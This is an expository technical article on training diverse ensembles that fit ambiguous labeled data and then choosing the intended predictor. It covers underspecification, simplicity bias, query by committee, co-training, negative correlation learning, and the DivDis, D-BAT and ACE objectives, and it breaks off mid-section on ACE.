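# Training diverse ensembles on ambiguous data and choosing the intended predictor

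## Training data that fits more than one rule

In supervised learning, a program infers a rule from labeled examples, such as photographs that people have sorted by subject. A set of examples often fits several rules equally well, but ordinary training returns only one of them and doesn't reveal that others exist. Since about 2022, several research groups have instead trained small ensembles of predictors that agree on the labeled data but disagree on unlabeled inputs. They then use a few extra labels, or a human judgment, to choose the predictor the designers wanted.

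*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) illustrates the problem with photographs of cows and camels. Suppose every cow in the labeled training photographs stands on grass and every camel stands on sand. A classifier that responds to the animal and one that responds only to the ground will both label every training photograph correctly. Both will also be right on new photographs that follow the same pattern, but they will disagree about a cow in a desert. Nothing in the labels favors one classifier over the other, and a person who knows what "cow" means brings that knowledge from outside the data.

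The designers here want the animal classifier, so that is the *intended rule*. The ground is a *spurious feature* because it predicts the label in training but not in deployment. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) defines a correlation as spurious when people do not expect it to hold in future as it has in the past. The photographs cannot show whether it will hold. A geographer sorting the same pictures into pasture and desert would count the animals as the spurious feature. *Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022) starts from the same problem, that training data alone do not always show which features will carry over to new conditions.

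### Underspecification and the near-optimal set

The general name for this situation is *underspecification*, where rules fit the training data equally well but give different answers on new inputs. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) applies the term to a whole training pipeline, which is underspecified when it could return many predictors with equally good scores on held-out data, a random part of the labeled data set aside for testing. This usual test can't show which rule a model has learned, because the cows in the held-out images stand on grass too.

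Lee and colleagues write the set of surviving rules as a formula. The labeled examples are the *source data*, and the unlabeled examples from the conditions of use are the *target data*. Let F be all the predictors that a given kind of network could become, and let L(f) be the expected error of predictor f on the source distribution. The *near-optimal set* is then

F(ε) = { f ∈ F : L(f) ≤ ε }

or, in words, every predictor whose source error is no larger than a small threshold ε. If L simply counts mistakes and ε is 1%, two members of the set can disagree on at most 2% of source inputs, because at least one of them is wrong wherever they disagree. So source data give almost no grounds for preferring one member, and more source data of the same kind would not change that. No such limit applies to target inputs, where two members may disagree on everything.

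The set is far too large to search directly. Lee and colleagues shrink it by treating two predictors as the same whenever they give the same answer on every target input. With n target photographs and two classes, there are at most 2ⁿ different lists of answers. That number can still be enormous, but we can now compare finite lists of predictions instead of functions.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a similar failure, in which the shortcut lowers the error on source data and the most accurate predictor therefore has to use it. They cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The marks may have reflected things the doctors knew that the photograph did not show, so making the classifier ignore them would lower its source accuracy. In the underspecified case, a cow classifier can ignore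 the grass without losing source accuracy, because a classifier that uses the animal is already in the near-optimal set and the training objective does not distinguish it from the others.

### Complete and incomplete correlation

In the 2019 version of the cows and camels example by Arjovsky and colleagues, most, but not all, of the cows were in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts. A classifier that follows the background therefore gets the exceptions in the training data wrong, such as cows on beaches. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of spurious correlation *incomplete*. In a *complete* spurious correlation, the spurious feature matches the label on every training example, so the background classifier belongs to the near-optimal set even at ε = 0.

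Arjovsky and colleagues proposed a remedy that depends on the correlation being incomplete. They imagine photographs from two countries, with cows on green pasture 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. A training method can exploit the fact that the link between cows and grass varies between the countries while the link between cows and their shape stays the same. If cows were on pasture 100% of the time in both countries, the method would have no variation to use.

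Waterbirds, a standard benchmark, consists of pictures of land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The background matches the type of bird in all but 240 of the 4,795 training images. Lee and colleagues left those 240 out to make a version in which the background always matches the bird.

### Mix rate and worst-group accuracy

Two quantities describe how far the candidate rules come apart and how badly a predictor does when they do. Take 20 labeled source photographs and 20 unlabeled target photographs, distributed like this:

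| | On grass | On sand |
|---|---|---|
| **Cow** | 10 source, 7 target | 0 source, 3 target |
| **Camel** | 0 source, 2 target | 10 source, 8 target |

The *mix rate* is the share of target inputs on which the candidate rules disagree. Here the animal rule and the background rule disagree on the three cows on sand and the two camels on grass, so the mix rate is 5 out of 20, or 25%. Daniels and colleagues define it for any number of rules, counting an input if any two of them differ. If two rules are independent and each splits the inputs evenly between two labels, the mix rate is 50%. With four such rules it is 87.5%, because all four agree on only 12.5% of inputs.

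Papers use different measures. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) uses the *spurious ratio*, the share of inputs on which the spurious rule agrees with the true one. With two rules, this is one minus the mix rate, so it is 75% in the table. Lee and colleagues vary a similarly named "mix ratio", but it describes the labeled source data, and zero means a complete correlation.

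*Worst-group accuracy* is a predictor's accuracy on the group where it does worst, with each cell of the table counted as a group. The background classifier gets 15 of the 20 target photographs right, an average accuracy of 75%, but its worst-group accuracy is zero. A predictor that labeled all the ordinary photographs correctly, along with one of the three cows on sand and one of the two camels on grass, would have an average accuracy of 85% and a worst-group accuracy of 33%.

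Some weightings make an average overstate a predictor's performance even more than this. For Waterbirds, *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022) computes accuracy for each group in the test set and weights the groups by their share of the *training* set. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) also uses training-set weights. With these weights, a perfect background classifier would average 95% on Waterbirds while misclassifying every bird on a mismatched background. In the cow and camel table it would average 100%, because the two mixed groups have no source photographs and therefore get zero weight.

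### Simplicity bias and random seeds

When several rules fit the training data, networks often learn the one that uses the simplest predictive feature, a tendency called *simplicity bias*. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured it with datasets in which every input coordinate predicted the label perfectly on its own. One cut separated the two classes on the simple coordinate, while on the others the classes alternated in five bands, so separating them took four cuts.

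After training, the researchers shuffled the values of chosen coordinates among the examples, which broke any link with the label. Shuffling the simple coordinate reduced the networks' accuracy to chance. Shuffling all the complex ones had no effect, even when there were 249 of them and only one simple one. The pattern held for images that stacked a handwritten digit on a picture of a vehicle, with zeros paired with cars and ones with trucks. Four standard image networks used the digit and ignored the vehicle, although one of them, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy when it had only the vehicles. In another dataset, the networks still relied on the simple coordinate even though it could predict only 95% of the labels and each complex coordinate could predict all of them, which gave them a test error of about 5%.

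All of these datasets are artificial. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that the early demonstrations used semi-synthetic data because features are easier to define in it. Their own rigorous analysis covers networks with one hidden layer. Shah and colleagues hypothesize that spurious features tend to be the simple ones, which is plausible because a patch of green is presumably easier to detect than the outline of a cow. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) gives the spurious feature a similar advantage by design, making the background signal in its synthetic cow and camel data 100 times as strong as the animal signal.

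Engineers can train an ordinary ensemble by training the same network several times from different random starting points, or seeds, in the hope that one run will learn the intended rule. On the datasets of Shah and colleagues, this helped a little because averaging smooths out individual errors, but the ensemble still ignored every complex feature.

Lee and colleagues compared seed ensembles with their own method, DivDis, on a toy problem whose inputs have three coordinates. They trained groups of two, three and five predictors, once independently and once with an added incentive to disagree. For each predictor, they measured the correlation between its output and each coordinate, rescaled these correlations to sum to one, and plotted the result as a point in a triangle with one corner per coordinate. The independently trained predictors landed near the middle, since their outputs correlated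 about equally with all three coordinates. The DivDis predictors spread out much closer to the corners.

In the two-coordinate task that the toy problem extends, both coordinates are equally easy to use, and standard training settles on a diagonal boundary between them. The diagonal fits the source data perfectly but classifies only half of the ambiguous inputs correctly, which is a different failure from the one Shah and colleagues found. The runs of a seed ensemble may therefore all use the same simple feature or all reach the same compromise, and in either case no member follows the intended rule. Choosing among the members cannot fix that. On the complete version of Waterbirds, the better of two independently trained networks had a worst-group accuracy of 36.0%, compared with 82.4% for DivDis.

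Seeds do make a difference. When D'Amour and colleagues retrained models for images, medical data and language, changing only arbitrary choices such as the seed, models with equal held-out scores behaved quite differently on tests designed to probe them. But nothing in the procedure steers one run toward the rule that the other runs missed.

### Why reweighting has nothing to work with

Other remedies give extra weight to the training examples on which the shortcut fails. Group DRO, the method of *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), minimizes the loss on whichever group has the highest loss. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains one network, then trains a second with more weight on the examples the first got wrong. In the ordinary Waterbirds data, the shortcut fails on 240 images whose backgrounds don't match the bird. Multiplying their weight by 19 makes them count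 about as much as the other 4,555 images together, so a classifier that relies on the background scores very poorly on the weighted training data.

When the correlation is complete, the mismatched groups contain no training images, so reweighting them has no effect. Group DRO can still balance cows on grass against camels on sand, but a classifier that uses only the background is perfect on both. JTT uses the first network's mistakes, but a network that follows the background makes none that would reveal its reliance on the background. On the version of Waterbirds with a complete correlation, Lee and colleagues measured worst-group accuracies below 50%, the level of random guessing, for both methods. They fairly point out that neither method was designed for this setting.

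The missing information must come from outside the source labels, and DivDis and related methods add it in two stages. In the *diversify stage*, several predictors learn to fit the source labels while giving different answers on the unlabeled target photographs, some of which show an animal on unexpected ground. In DivDis, each predictor is a *head*, a small output layer on a shared network called the *backbone*. D-BAT, from Pagliardini and colleagues, and ACE, from Daniels and colleagues, have the same aim but use different training objectives. If this works, one predictor relies on the animal and another on the ground. The *disambiguate stage* then chooses between them using information the first stage lacked. Here, the label of one photograph of a cow in the desert is enough. Benoit and colleagues consider the diversify stage critical because the second stage cannot recover a rule that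 none of the predictors learned.

### Ambiguous goals

An agent's goal can be ambiguous in the same way as a label. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, and two goals that earn the same reward in every training situation are as hard to tell apart as the two cow classifiers. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) used training levels of the video game CoinRun in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, so getting the coin and running to the right came to the same thing. *Goal misgeneralization* occurs when an agent stays competent in new conditions but pursues a goal other than the intended one. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues illustrate it with an agent that had to visit colored spheres in the right order and had trained alongside an expert partner that did so. When they replaced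 the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skillfully around the obstacles and was penalized repeatedly. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a failure of capability and not evidence about its goal. Under their definition, it is enough that the behavior fits the unintended goal and that the agent could have achieved the intended one; the agent need not represent a goal internally. The two goals can be told apart in a situation where they call for different actions, the counterpart of a cow on sand. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls game levels that do this "distinguishing levels".

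## Earlier learning methods built on agreement and disagreement

Researchers compared the predictions of several learners on the same inputs decades before DivDis. *Query by committee* uses disagreement to choose which inputs a person should label. *Co-training* uses agreement on unlabeled inputs to make up for a shortage of labels, and *negative correlation learning* trains ensemble members to differ so that their errors cancel when their predictions are averaged.

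### Query by committee

Labels often cost much more than inputs. For example, a computer can collect speech recordings automatically, but a person has to transcribe them. *Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) proposed a way for a learner to choose which inputs to have labeled.

Their method works on the *version space*, the set of all rules in a given class that agree with every labeled example so far. If f(x) is the answer that rule f gives on input x, and the labeled examples are (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ), then

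V = { f : f(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every i from 1 to n }

The version space is nearly the same as the near-optimal set at ε = 0, but it is defined by errors on the labeled examples rather than by expected error over the whole source distribution.

A new input divides the version space into the rules that answer yes and the rules that answer no. The label then eliminates one of the two parts. If every rule gives the same answer, the label eliminates nothing. If a share F of the version space answers yes, the expected information from the label, in bits, is

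H(F) = −F log₂ F − (1 − F) log₂ (1 − F)

The expected information gained from an input's label is largest, at one bit, when the input splits the version space in half. It is only 0.08 bits when 1% of the version space disagrees with the rest.

Seung and colleagues illustrate this with a guessing game. The learner has to find a hidden cutoff between 0 and 1, and is told whether each number it submits is above or below the cutoff. Suppose the answers so far place the cutoff between 0.4 and 0.6. A random number then has an 80% chance of falling outside that interval and adding no information, but submitting 0.5 halves the interval. A cutoff picked at random from the version space misclassifies, on average, a share of inputs equal to a third of the interval's length. The expected error is therefore about 5.6% after ten random numbers and 0.03% after ten halvings.

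For most models nobody can compute the volume of the version space, let alone find an input that halves it. Seung and colleagues therefore draw a committee of an even number of rules at random from the version space and look for an input that splits the committee evenly. They studied the method mathematically and in simulations on perceptrons, which separate two classes with a flat boundary. The error eventually fell in inverse proportion to the number of labels with random inputs, but exponentially with the committee. Early in training, a committee of two did hardly better than random inputs. Finding an input that divided the committee took longer as the committee improved.

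Freund, Seung and colleagues (1997), in *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm*, proved a more general result for a committee of two. For each unlabeled input, the learner draws two rules from the version space and discards the input if they agree. If they disagree, it requests the label and removes every rule that got it wrong. When an input splits the version space into shares F and 1 − F, the learner requests its label with probability 2F(1 − F). The learner stops after a long enough run of discarded inputs. For a tolerated error of 1% and a 5% risk of failure, that run is about 900 inputs once the learner has requested ten labels.

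Under their assumptions, the number of unlabeled inputs the learner needs grows roughly as 1/ε, where ε is the tolerated error, but the number of labels grows only as log(1/ε). Reducing ε tenfold takes about ten times as many unlabeled inputs but adds only a roughly fixed number of labels.

The assumptions are strong. Some rule in the class must produce every label without noise, and the class must have a finite VC dimension, a standard measure of its flexibility. The intended rule must come from a known prior probability distribution over rules, and the learner must be able to draw rules from the version space according to that prior. The prior can be somewhat wrong, as long as it doesn't understate the probability of any group of rules by more than a constant factor. The requested labels must also always provide at least some minimum amount of information on average. Freund and colleagues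 proved this last condition for perceptrons when the inputs and the prior are close to uniform, for a learner that begins by requesting the label of every input it sees.

They also showed that information gain alone is a poor guide to which labels to request. Suppose there are two types of input, each with its own hidden cutoff. A learner that constructs its own inputs could gain a full bit of information from every label by repeatedly halving the interval that could contain the first type's cutoff, while learning nothing about the second. Drawing inputs from the distribution on which the learner will be tested avoids this, because inputs of the second type keep arriving and the committee keeps disagreeing about them. It also avoids a problem that Freund and colleagues report from earlier work on handwriting, in which a program that constructed its own inputs produced many images with no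 recognizable character.

An older algorithm by Cohn, Atlas and Ladner obtains a label for an input whenever *any* two rules in the version space disagree on it. These inputs form the region of disagreement. If the version space contains only the candidate rules and the inputs come from the target distribution, the probability of this region is the mix rate. In *Rates of Convergence in Active Learning*, Hanneke (2011) analyzed how many labels such methods save when labels are noisy, a question Freund and colleagues had left open. The saving depends on how quickly the region grows as the version space expands to include rules further from the best one. The distance between two rules is the share of inputs on which they differ. The *disagreement coefficient* is the largest ratio of the region's probability to the maximum distance allowed from the best rule. It is 2 for a single cutoff on uniform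 inputs, but 100 for a rule that picks out an interval covering 1% of them, so disagreement narrows the search much less in the second case. Hanneke proved that when the coefficient is finite and the noise meets certain conditions, these methods have faster learning rates than those known for labels on randomly chosen inputs.

### Co-training

In *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, Blum and Mitchell (1998) wanted to classify web pages using only a few labeled examples. Each page had two descriptions, or *views*: the words on the page and the words in the links pointing to it. Blum and Mitchell assumed that either view alone would be enough to classify the page correctly, given enough labels.

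Under this assumption, unlabeled pages can rule out candidate classifiers. Suppose one classifier uses only the page and another uses only the links. If they disagree on a page that actually occurs, they cannot both be right, so the learner can reject the pair without knowing the page's label. Blum and Mitchell call a pair *compatible* with the data distribution if it disagrees with probability zero. Labels can also spread through the unlabeled data. Two pages with identical text must have the same label even if different links point to them, and any other page with one of those links must have that label too. In the extreme case where unlabeled data connect all the positive examples to one another and all the negative ones to one another, one label for each group is enough.

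Blum and Mitchell's main theorem needs a stronger condition, *conditional independence*. Among pages of the same class, the words on a page must carry no information about the words in the links to it. Suppose the word "handouts" is a weak sign of a course home page. A learner can use its presence as a rough label and train a link classifier on those labels. Many of the labels will be wrong, but within each class the mistakes are random with respect to the links, so a method that tolerates random label noise can still learn the correct link rule. Blum and Mitchell prove that a weak initial predictor and unlabeled data are then sufficient. They doubt that real data meet the condition, and they point out that it leaves only four compatible pairs: the correct one, its exact opposite, and the two that give every page the same label.

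Their algorithm first trains one classifier per view on the labeled pages. In each round, each classifier labels the few unlabeled pages it is most confident about, and these join the training set for both. Blum and Mitchell tested this by looking for course home pages among 1,051 pages from four computer science departments. They began with 12 labeled pages, and the classifiers supplied eight new labels in each of 30 rounds. The error of the page classifier fell from 12.9% to 6.2%, and that of the two classifiers combined fell from 11.1% to 5.0%. The link classifier's error fell only from 12.4% to 11.6%, perhaps because links contain so few words. Labeling every page "not a course page" would have given an error of 22%. These figures are averages over five random splits of a single dataset, so the evidence is encouraging but limited.

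Jain, Tsipras and Mądry (2021), in *Combining Diverse Feature Priors*, later used co-training against spurious correlations. Photographs don't come in two ready-made views, so they built two kinds of model that have to use different features. One received only the edges in each image, so it relied mostly on shape, while the other processed only small patches and relied mostly on texture and color. On STL-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles, the correlation between the two models' correct answers was 0.21, compared with 0.55 for two standard networks that differed only in their random seed.

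The researchers then gave each class of labeled STL-10 photographs its own color tint, with no link between tint and class in the unlabeled and test photographs. A second task was to classify faces in the CelebA dataset as male or female. Every labeled woman was blond and no labeled man was, but hair color and gender were unrelated in the unlabeled data. The table gives test accuracy after each model trained on the labeled data alone, after it trained further on its own guesses for the unlabeled data, and after the two models instead labeled data for each other.

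| | Labeled data only | Own guesses | Co-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tinted STL-10, edge model** | 56.0% | 57.3% | 57.7% |
| **Tinted STL-10, patch model** | 13.1% | 13.5% | 55.3% |
| **CelebA, edge model** | 80.9% | 85.7% | 89.6% |
| **CelebA, patch model** | 69.4% | 64.9% | 91.4% |

Training the patch model on its own predictions helped little or not at all, because those predictions also relied on color. The edge model's predictions on unlabeled images contradicted the color rule, so the patch model had to use other features to match them. On CelebA the edge model also learned from the patch model. The gains were large on data where the spurious feature was completely correlated with the label, but they depend on two conditions that Jain and colleagues state. The correlation must be absent from the unlabeled data, and at least one of the models must have difficulty using the spurious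 feature. Here, edge detection had removed most of the color before training began. If the spurious feature had been a shape, training on the edge model's predictions would presumably have led the patch model to rely on that shape.

### Negative correlation learning

Negative correlation learning is a way of training an ensemble whose final answer is the average of its members' outputs. Its mathematical basis is a formula that Krogh and Vedelsby, in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, published in 1994. Suppose M predictors output the numbers f₁ to f_M for an input whose true value is t, and let f̄ be their average. Each predictor's error, fᵢ − t, is the sum of (fᵢ − f̄) and (f̄ − t). Squaring this sum and averaging over the predictors removes the cross term, because the deviations from an average add up to zero. Rearranging what remains gives

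(f̄ − t)² = (1/M) Σ (fᵢ − t)² − (1/M) Σ (fᵢ − f̄)²

The left side is the ensemble's squared error, and the first term on the right is the average squared error of its members. Krogh and Vedelsby call the last term the *ambiguity*. It measures how much the members disagree, so for a given average error, more disagreement means a lower ensemble error.

Suppose the true value is 10 and three predictors output 8, 11 and 14. Their squared errors are 4, 1 and 16, which average 7. Their mean output is 11, and the squared distances from it are 9, 0 and 9. The ambiguity is the average of these squared distances, 6. The ensemble's squared error is therefore 7 − 6 = 1, which equals (11 − 10)².

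The ambiguity doesn't depend on the label t, so it can be measured on unlabeled inputs. Krogh and Vedelsby used this to extend query by committee to numerical outputs. They trained five networks to learn a square wave. At each step, they picked the input with the largest ambiguity from 800 random ones and added it, with its label, to the training set. The networks learned the curve with fewer examples than when the inputs were chosen at random. Since the ensemble's squared error can't be negative, the formula also implies that the members' average error is at least as large as the ambiguity. High ambiguity therefore guarantees a high average error, but the average error can also be high when ambiguity is low, because all the members may be making the same mistake.

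Liu and Yao, in *Ensemble learning via negative correlation* (1999), trained all the networks of an ensemble at the same time, with a penalty in each network's loss. For network i the loss on a labeled example is

eᵢ = ½(fᵢ − t)² + λpᵢ, where pᵢ = (fᵢ − f̄) Σ_{j≠i} (fⱼ − f̄)

The penalty is low when network i is on the opposite side of the average from the others. The deviations add up to zero, so the other networks' deviations sum to −(fᵢ − f̄), which gives pᵢ = −(fᵢ − f̄)². This is the negative of the network's own contribution to the ambiguity. In the example, the three penalties are −9, 0 and −9.

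Liu and Yao had chosen the penalty as a heuristic. Brown, Wyatt and Tiňo (2005), in *Managing Diversity in Regression Ensembles*, derived the same training rule from the decomposition. They took half the ensemble's squared error, multiplied the ambiguity term by λ, and differentiated with respect to one network's output. Apart from a constant factor of 1/M, the result is

(fᵢ − t) − λ(fᵢ − f̄)

Liu and Yao used the same gradient. They obtained it by treating f̄ as a constant when they differentiated the penalty, although f̄ depends on fᵢ. Brown and colleagues showed that using the exact derivative only rescales λ, by a factor of 2(1 − 1/M), which is 4/3 for three networks.

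At λ = 0 each network trains independently. At λ = 1 every network has the same gradient, f̄ − t, so the ensemble trains as one large network. The table gives the gradients for the three predictors in the example. Training moves each output in the direction opposite to its gradient, so a positive gradient lowers the output.

| Output (true value 10) | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **8** | −2 | −0.5 | 1 |
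| **11** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **14** | 4 | 2.5 | 1 |

At λ = 1, training lowers the output of 8 even though it is already too low. If each output moves by the full gradient, the three become 7, 10 and 13. Their average is now 10, which is correct, but the first predictor's squared error has risen from 4 to 9. If the networks could output anything, λ = 0 would be better here, since it would move all three outputs to 10. But real networks have errors that training can't remove, and the penalty helps those errors cancel in the average.

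Brown and colleagues found that the method helped most in large ensembles of simple networks. With 12 small networks predicting a property of chemical compounds, it reduced the mean squared error to 0.587, compared with 0.769 for independently trained networks. On Boston house prices, however, two standard ensemble methods, bagging and boosting, did significantly better. Setting λ too high made the network weights grow without limit. According to *Regularized negative correlation learning for neural network ensembles*, λ = 1 also makes an ensemble prone to fitting noise in the training data. Most of this theory concerns numerical outputs, but *Deep Negative Correlation Classification* extends the approach to deep networks that sort inputs into classes.

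### The three methods on a complete correlation

In the cow and camel example, the ground matches the animal in every labeled photograph but in only 15 of the 20 target photographs. Query by committee could find the intended rule here if a committee member followed it. As a crude model of simplicity bias, suppose that 99% of the version space follows the ground and 1% follows the animal. Two random draws then include one rule of each kind about 2% of the time. At a mix rate of 25%, the learner would examine about 200 target photographs, on average, before requesting a label. That label would eliminate every rule that follows the ground.

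This calculation assumes a fresh draw from the version space for each photograph. In practice, a committee is a few trained networks, and if all of them classify by the ground, they will agree that every cow in the desert is a camel. Query by committee samples its members but does nothing to make them differ. The guarantee from Freund and colleagues is also an average over intended rules drawn from the prior, so it offers little protection if the designers want a rule that the prior makes unlikely. DivDis first trains its heads to disagree, and can then use their disagreement to choose which target photographs to label.

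In co-training, the animal and the ground could serve as the two views. Blum and Mitchell define the degree of compatibility of two classifiers as the probability that they agree, and their analysis assumes that it is 100%. The animal rule and the ground rule agree on only 75% of photographs, which is one minus the mix rate. The theory therefore excludes the photographs that could distinguish the two rules. In practice, the ground classifier might label a cow on sand as a camel and add it to the other classifier's training data. The two classifiers would move toward agreement, but the source labels don't determine which rule they would agree on.

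Negative correlation learning rewards disagreement only on the labeled training inputs. Once the animal predictor and the ground predictor both fit every source photograph, each output equals both the average and the true label. The gradient is then zero for every λ, so the penalty doesn't affect their predictions for a cow on sand. *Semisupervised Negative Correlation Learning* (Chen, Jiang and Yao, 2018) added a penalty on unlabeled data, which brings the method closer to the disagreement losses of DivDis and D-BAT. Averaging would still be a problem. If 1 stands for "cow", the animal predictor outputs 1 for a cow on sand and the ground predictor outputs 0, so the ensemble outputs 0.5. Its squared error is 0.25, half the average error of its two members, which is consistent with the decomposition. The animal predictor alone would have no error.

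## Writing a training objective that rewards disagreement

Negative correlation learning has no further effect once every predictor fits the labeled photographs. DivDis, D-BAT and ACE avoid this by comparing predictions on unlabeled target inputs. All three minimize a sum of this form:

total loss = source loss + weight × target loss

The source loss is *cross-entropy*, the average of −log p, where p is the probability that a predictor gives to the correct label. With natural logarithms, the loss on a labeled example is 0.01 when p is 99%, 0.69 when it is 50%, and 4.6 when it is 1%. The methods differ in their target loss and in whether the predictors train together. In the formulas below, pᵢ(y|x) is the probability that predictor i gives to label y on input x, where y is 1 for "cow" and 0 for "camel".

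### DivDis: independent predictions

Lee and colleagues train all the heads at once and penalize each pair for *mutual information*, a measure of how much one head's answer reveals about the other's. Let Pᵢⱼ(a, b) be the share of target inputs on which head i answers a and head j answers b, and let Pᵢ(a) and Pⱼ(b) be the shares for each head alone. The penalty is

L_MI(i, j) = Σₐ Σ_b Pᵢⱼ(a, b) log [ Pᵢⱼ(a, b) / (Pᵢ(a) Pⱼ(b)) ]

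Mutual information is zero when the two heads' answers are statistically independent, meaning that every joint share equals the product of the separate shares. For the 20 target photographs of cows and camels described earlier, the animal rule and the ground rule have a mutual information of 0.13 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Two copies of the animal rule would have 0.69 nats.

Gradient-based training needs these shares to change smoothly with the network's weights. A program can estimate Pᵢⱼ(a, b) by averaging the product pᵢ(a|x) pⱼ(b|x) over a batch of target inputs, which avoids rounding each prediction to a definite answer.

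A head could also bring its mutual information to zero by giving the same answer for every target photograph, because a constant answer reveals nothing. To discourage this, DivDis has an optional penalty on the proportions of each head's answers:

L_reg(i) = Σₐ Pᵢ(a) log [ Pᵢ(a) / P(a) ]

Here P(a) is the share of label a that the designers expect in the target data. They can copy it from the source data if they expect similar proportions, and Lee and colleagues found that the results were not very sensitive to it. If P is half cows and half camels, a head that always predicts "camel" gets a penalty of 0.69, while the ground rule, which predicts "cow" on nine of the 20 photographs, gets a penalty of 0.005.

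The full objective is

Σᵢ L_xent(i) + λ₁ Σ_{i≠j} L_MI(i, j) + λ₂ Σᵢ L_reg(i)

where L_xent(i) is the cross-entropy of head i on the source data, and the designers choose the weights λ₁ and λ₂. Training repeats four steps until the losses settle:

1. Draw a batch of labeled source inputs and a batch of unlabeled target inputs.
2. Run both batches through the backbone and every head.
3. Compute the cross-entropy on the source batch, the mutual information on the target batch, and the penalty on label proportions.
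4. Adjust the backbone and all the heads to reduce the weighted sum.

Each training step takes about twice the time and memory of an ordinary one, mainly because the network processes two batches. In the two-coordinate toy task, the heads first learned similar functions that fit the source data, and each came to rely on a different coordinate only later.

Rewarding the heads for giving opposite answers would not ensure that they use different features. Lee and colleagues explain the problem with an "adversary", a head that fits the source data but reverses another head's answer on every target input. If the first head responds to the animal, its adversary also responds to the animal and then reverses the answer. DivDis instead penalizes mutual information between heads, which is as high for a head and its adversary as for a head and its copy (0.69 nats when the labels are balanced), so it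 discourages both.

DivDis has a different weakness, because an undecided head can also satisfy its terms on target data. Suppose one head gives every target photograph a 50% chance of showing a cow. With the averaged estimate above, its mutual information with any other head is zero. If the expected proportions are half and half, the penalty on label proportions is zero too. Only the source loss then pushes the head toward confident predictions, and it does not apply to a cow on sand. In a related criticism, Daniels and colleagues point out that DivDis has no term that favors confident predictions on target inputs, and argue that its heads can therefore end up with blends of the candidate rules.

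### D-BAT: disagreement with an earlier predictor

D-BAT starts from a worst-case argument. Suppose that ordinary training has produced a predictor h₁, and the designers want to know how often it will differ from the intended rule h* on target inputs. They have no target labels, so they can't measure this directly. Pagliardini and colleagues assume that h* belongs to H, the set of predictors with the lowest possible source loss. The unknown quantity then has an upper limit:

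D(h₁, h*) ≤ max over h in H of D(h₁, h)

where D(h₁, h) is the expected disagreement between two predictors on target inputs. The right-hand side needs no target labels. It asks which predictor, among those that fit the source data, differs most from h₁. If h₁ follows the ground in the cow and camel example, the left-hand side is 25%, and the search on the right must find at least that much disagreement because the animal rule is one of the candidates. The idea comes from *discrepancy theory*, which bounds a model's error on new data by the largest disagreement between candidate rules. Pagliardini and colleagues tighten the usual version by considering only rules that fit the training data.

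D-BAT trains a second predictor, h₂, to approximate the maximum. Pagliardini and colleagues replace the requirement that h₂ fit the source data perfectly with an ordinary source loss, and they minimize a measure of agreement instead of maximizing disagreement. For two classes, the agreement term on a target input x is

A(x) = −log [ p₁(0|x) p₂(1|x) + p₁(1|x) p₂(0|x) ]

The expression in brackets is the probability that two labels differ when one is drawn at random from each predictor's output. Suppose h₁ classifies by the ground and gives a cow on sand a 99% chance of being a camel. If h₂ does the same, the labels differ with probability 0.0198 and the loss is 3.92. If h₂ is instead 99% sure of "cow", the probability rises to 0.9802 and the loss falls to 0.02.

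The models train one after another:

1. Train h₁ on the source data in the ordinary way, then freeze it.
2. Start h₂ from random weights, and draw labeled source inputs and unlabeled target inputs.
3. Adjust h₂ to reduce its source cross-entropy plus α times A(x) on the target inputs, and repeat.
4. For a larger ensemble, freeze h₂ and train the next model in the same way, averaging the agreement term over all the earlier models.

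Pagliardini and colleagues proved that this works in a simple case. Two binary features, such as color and shape, predict the label equally well in the source data, and h₁ uses only color. If the two features conflict on every target input (a mix rate of 100%), the h₂ that minimizes the objective uses only shape.

The same objective could train both predictors together. Pagliardini and colleagues had some success with this but found the training unstable, and the formula may explain why. The agreement term pushes h₂ away from whichever label h₁ favors on an input. With h₁ frozen, the direction for each input stays fixed. When both predictors can change and both give "cow" a 90% probability, the term pushes both toward "camel". They may cross 50% together, after which it pushes both back toward "cow". At exactly 50% each, it pushes neither, although the term still equals 0.69.

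Joint training can also miss the simplest rule. On a two-dimensional toy problem, it produced two different, relatively simple boundaries, but both were more complex than the one ordinary training finds. Training in sequence found that one first and then another. Since nobody knows in advance whether the simplest feature is spurious, Pagliardini and colleagues want to keep the predictor that uses it.

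However, sequential training depends on starting with a useful h₁. Daniels and colleagues point out that when neither feature is much simpler than the other, ordinary training may learn a compromise between them. In the two-coordinate toy task, this compromise is a diagonal boundary that gets half of the ambiguous inputs right. A second predictor that disagrees with the first on all the ambiguous inputs gets the other half right. The two predictors disagree as much as possible, but neither follows either coordinate.

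### ACE: disagreement on selected inputs

D-BAT penalizes agreement on every target photograph, even one of an ordinary cow on grass. ACE applies its target loss only to the inputs where the heads are already closest to disagreeing, and trains the heads to disagree more confidently there. The designers choose ACE's main setting, a lower bound on the mix rate.

Daniels and colleagues define a *disagreement group* as any combination of answers that is not unanimous. Two heads have two such groups, (cow, camel) and (camel, cow), and F heads have 2^F − 2. For group g, let cⱼ be the answer it assigns to head j. The probability that input x belongs to the group is the product of the heads' probabilities for those answers:

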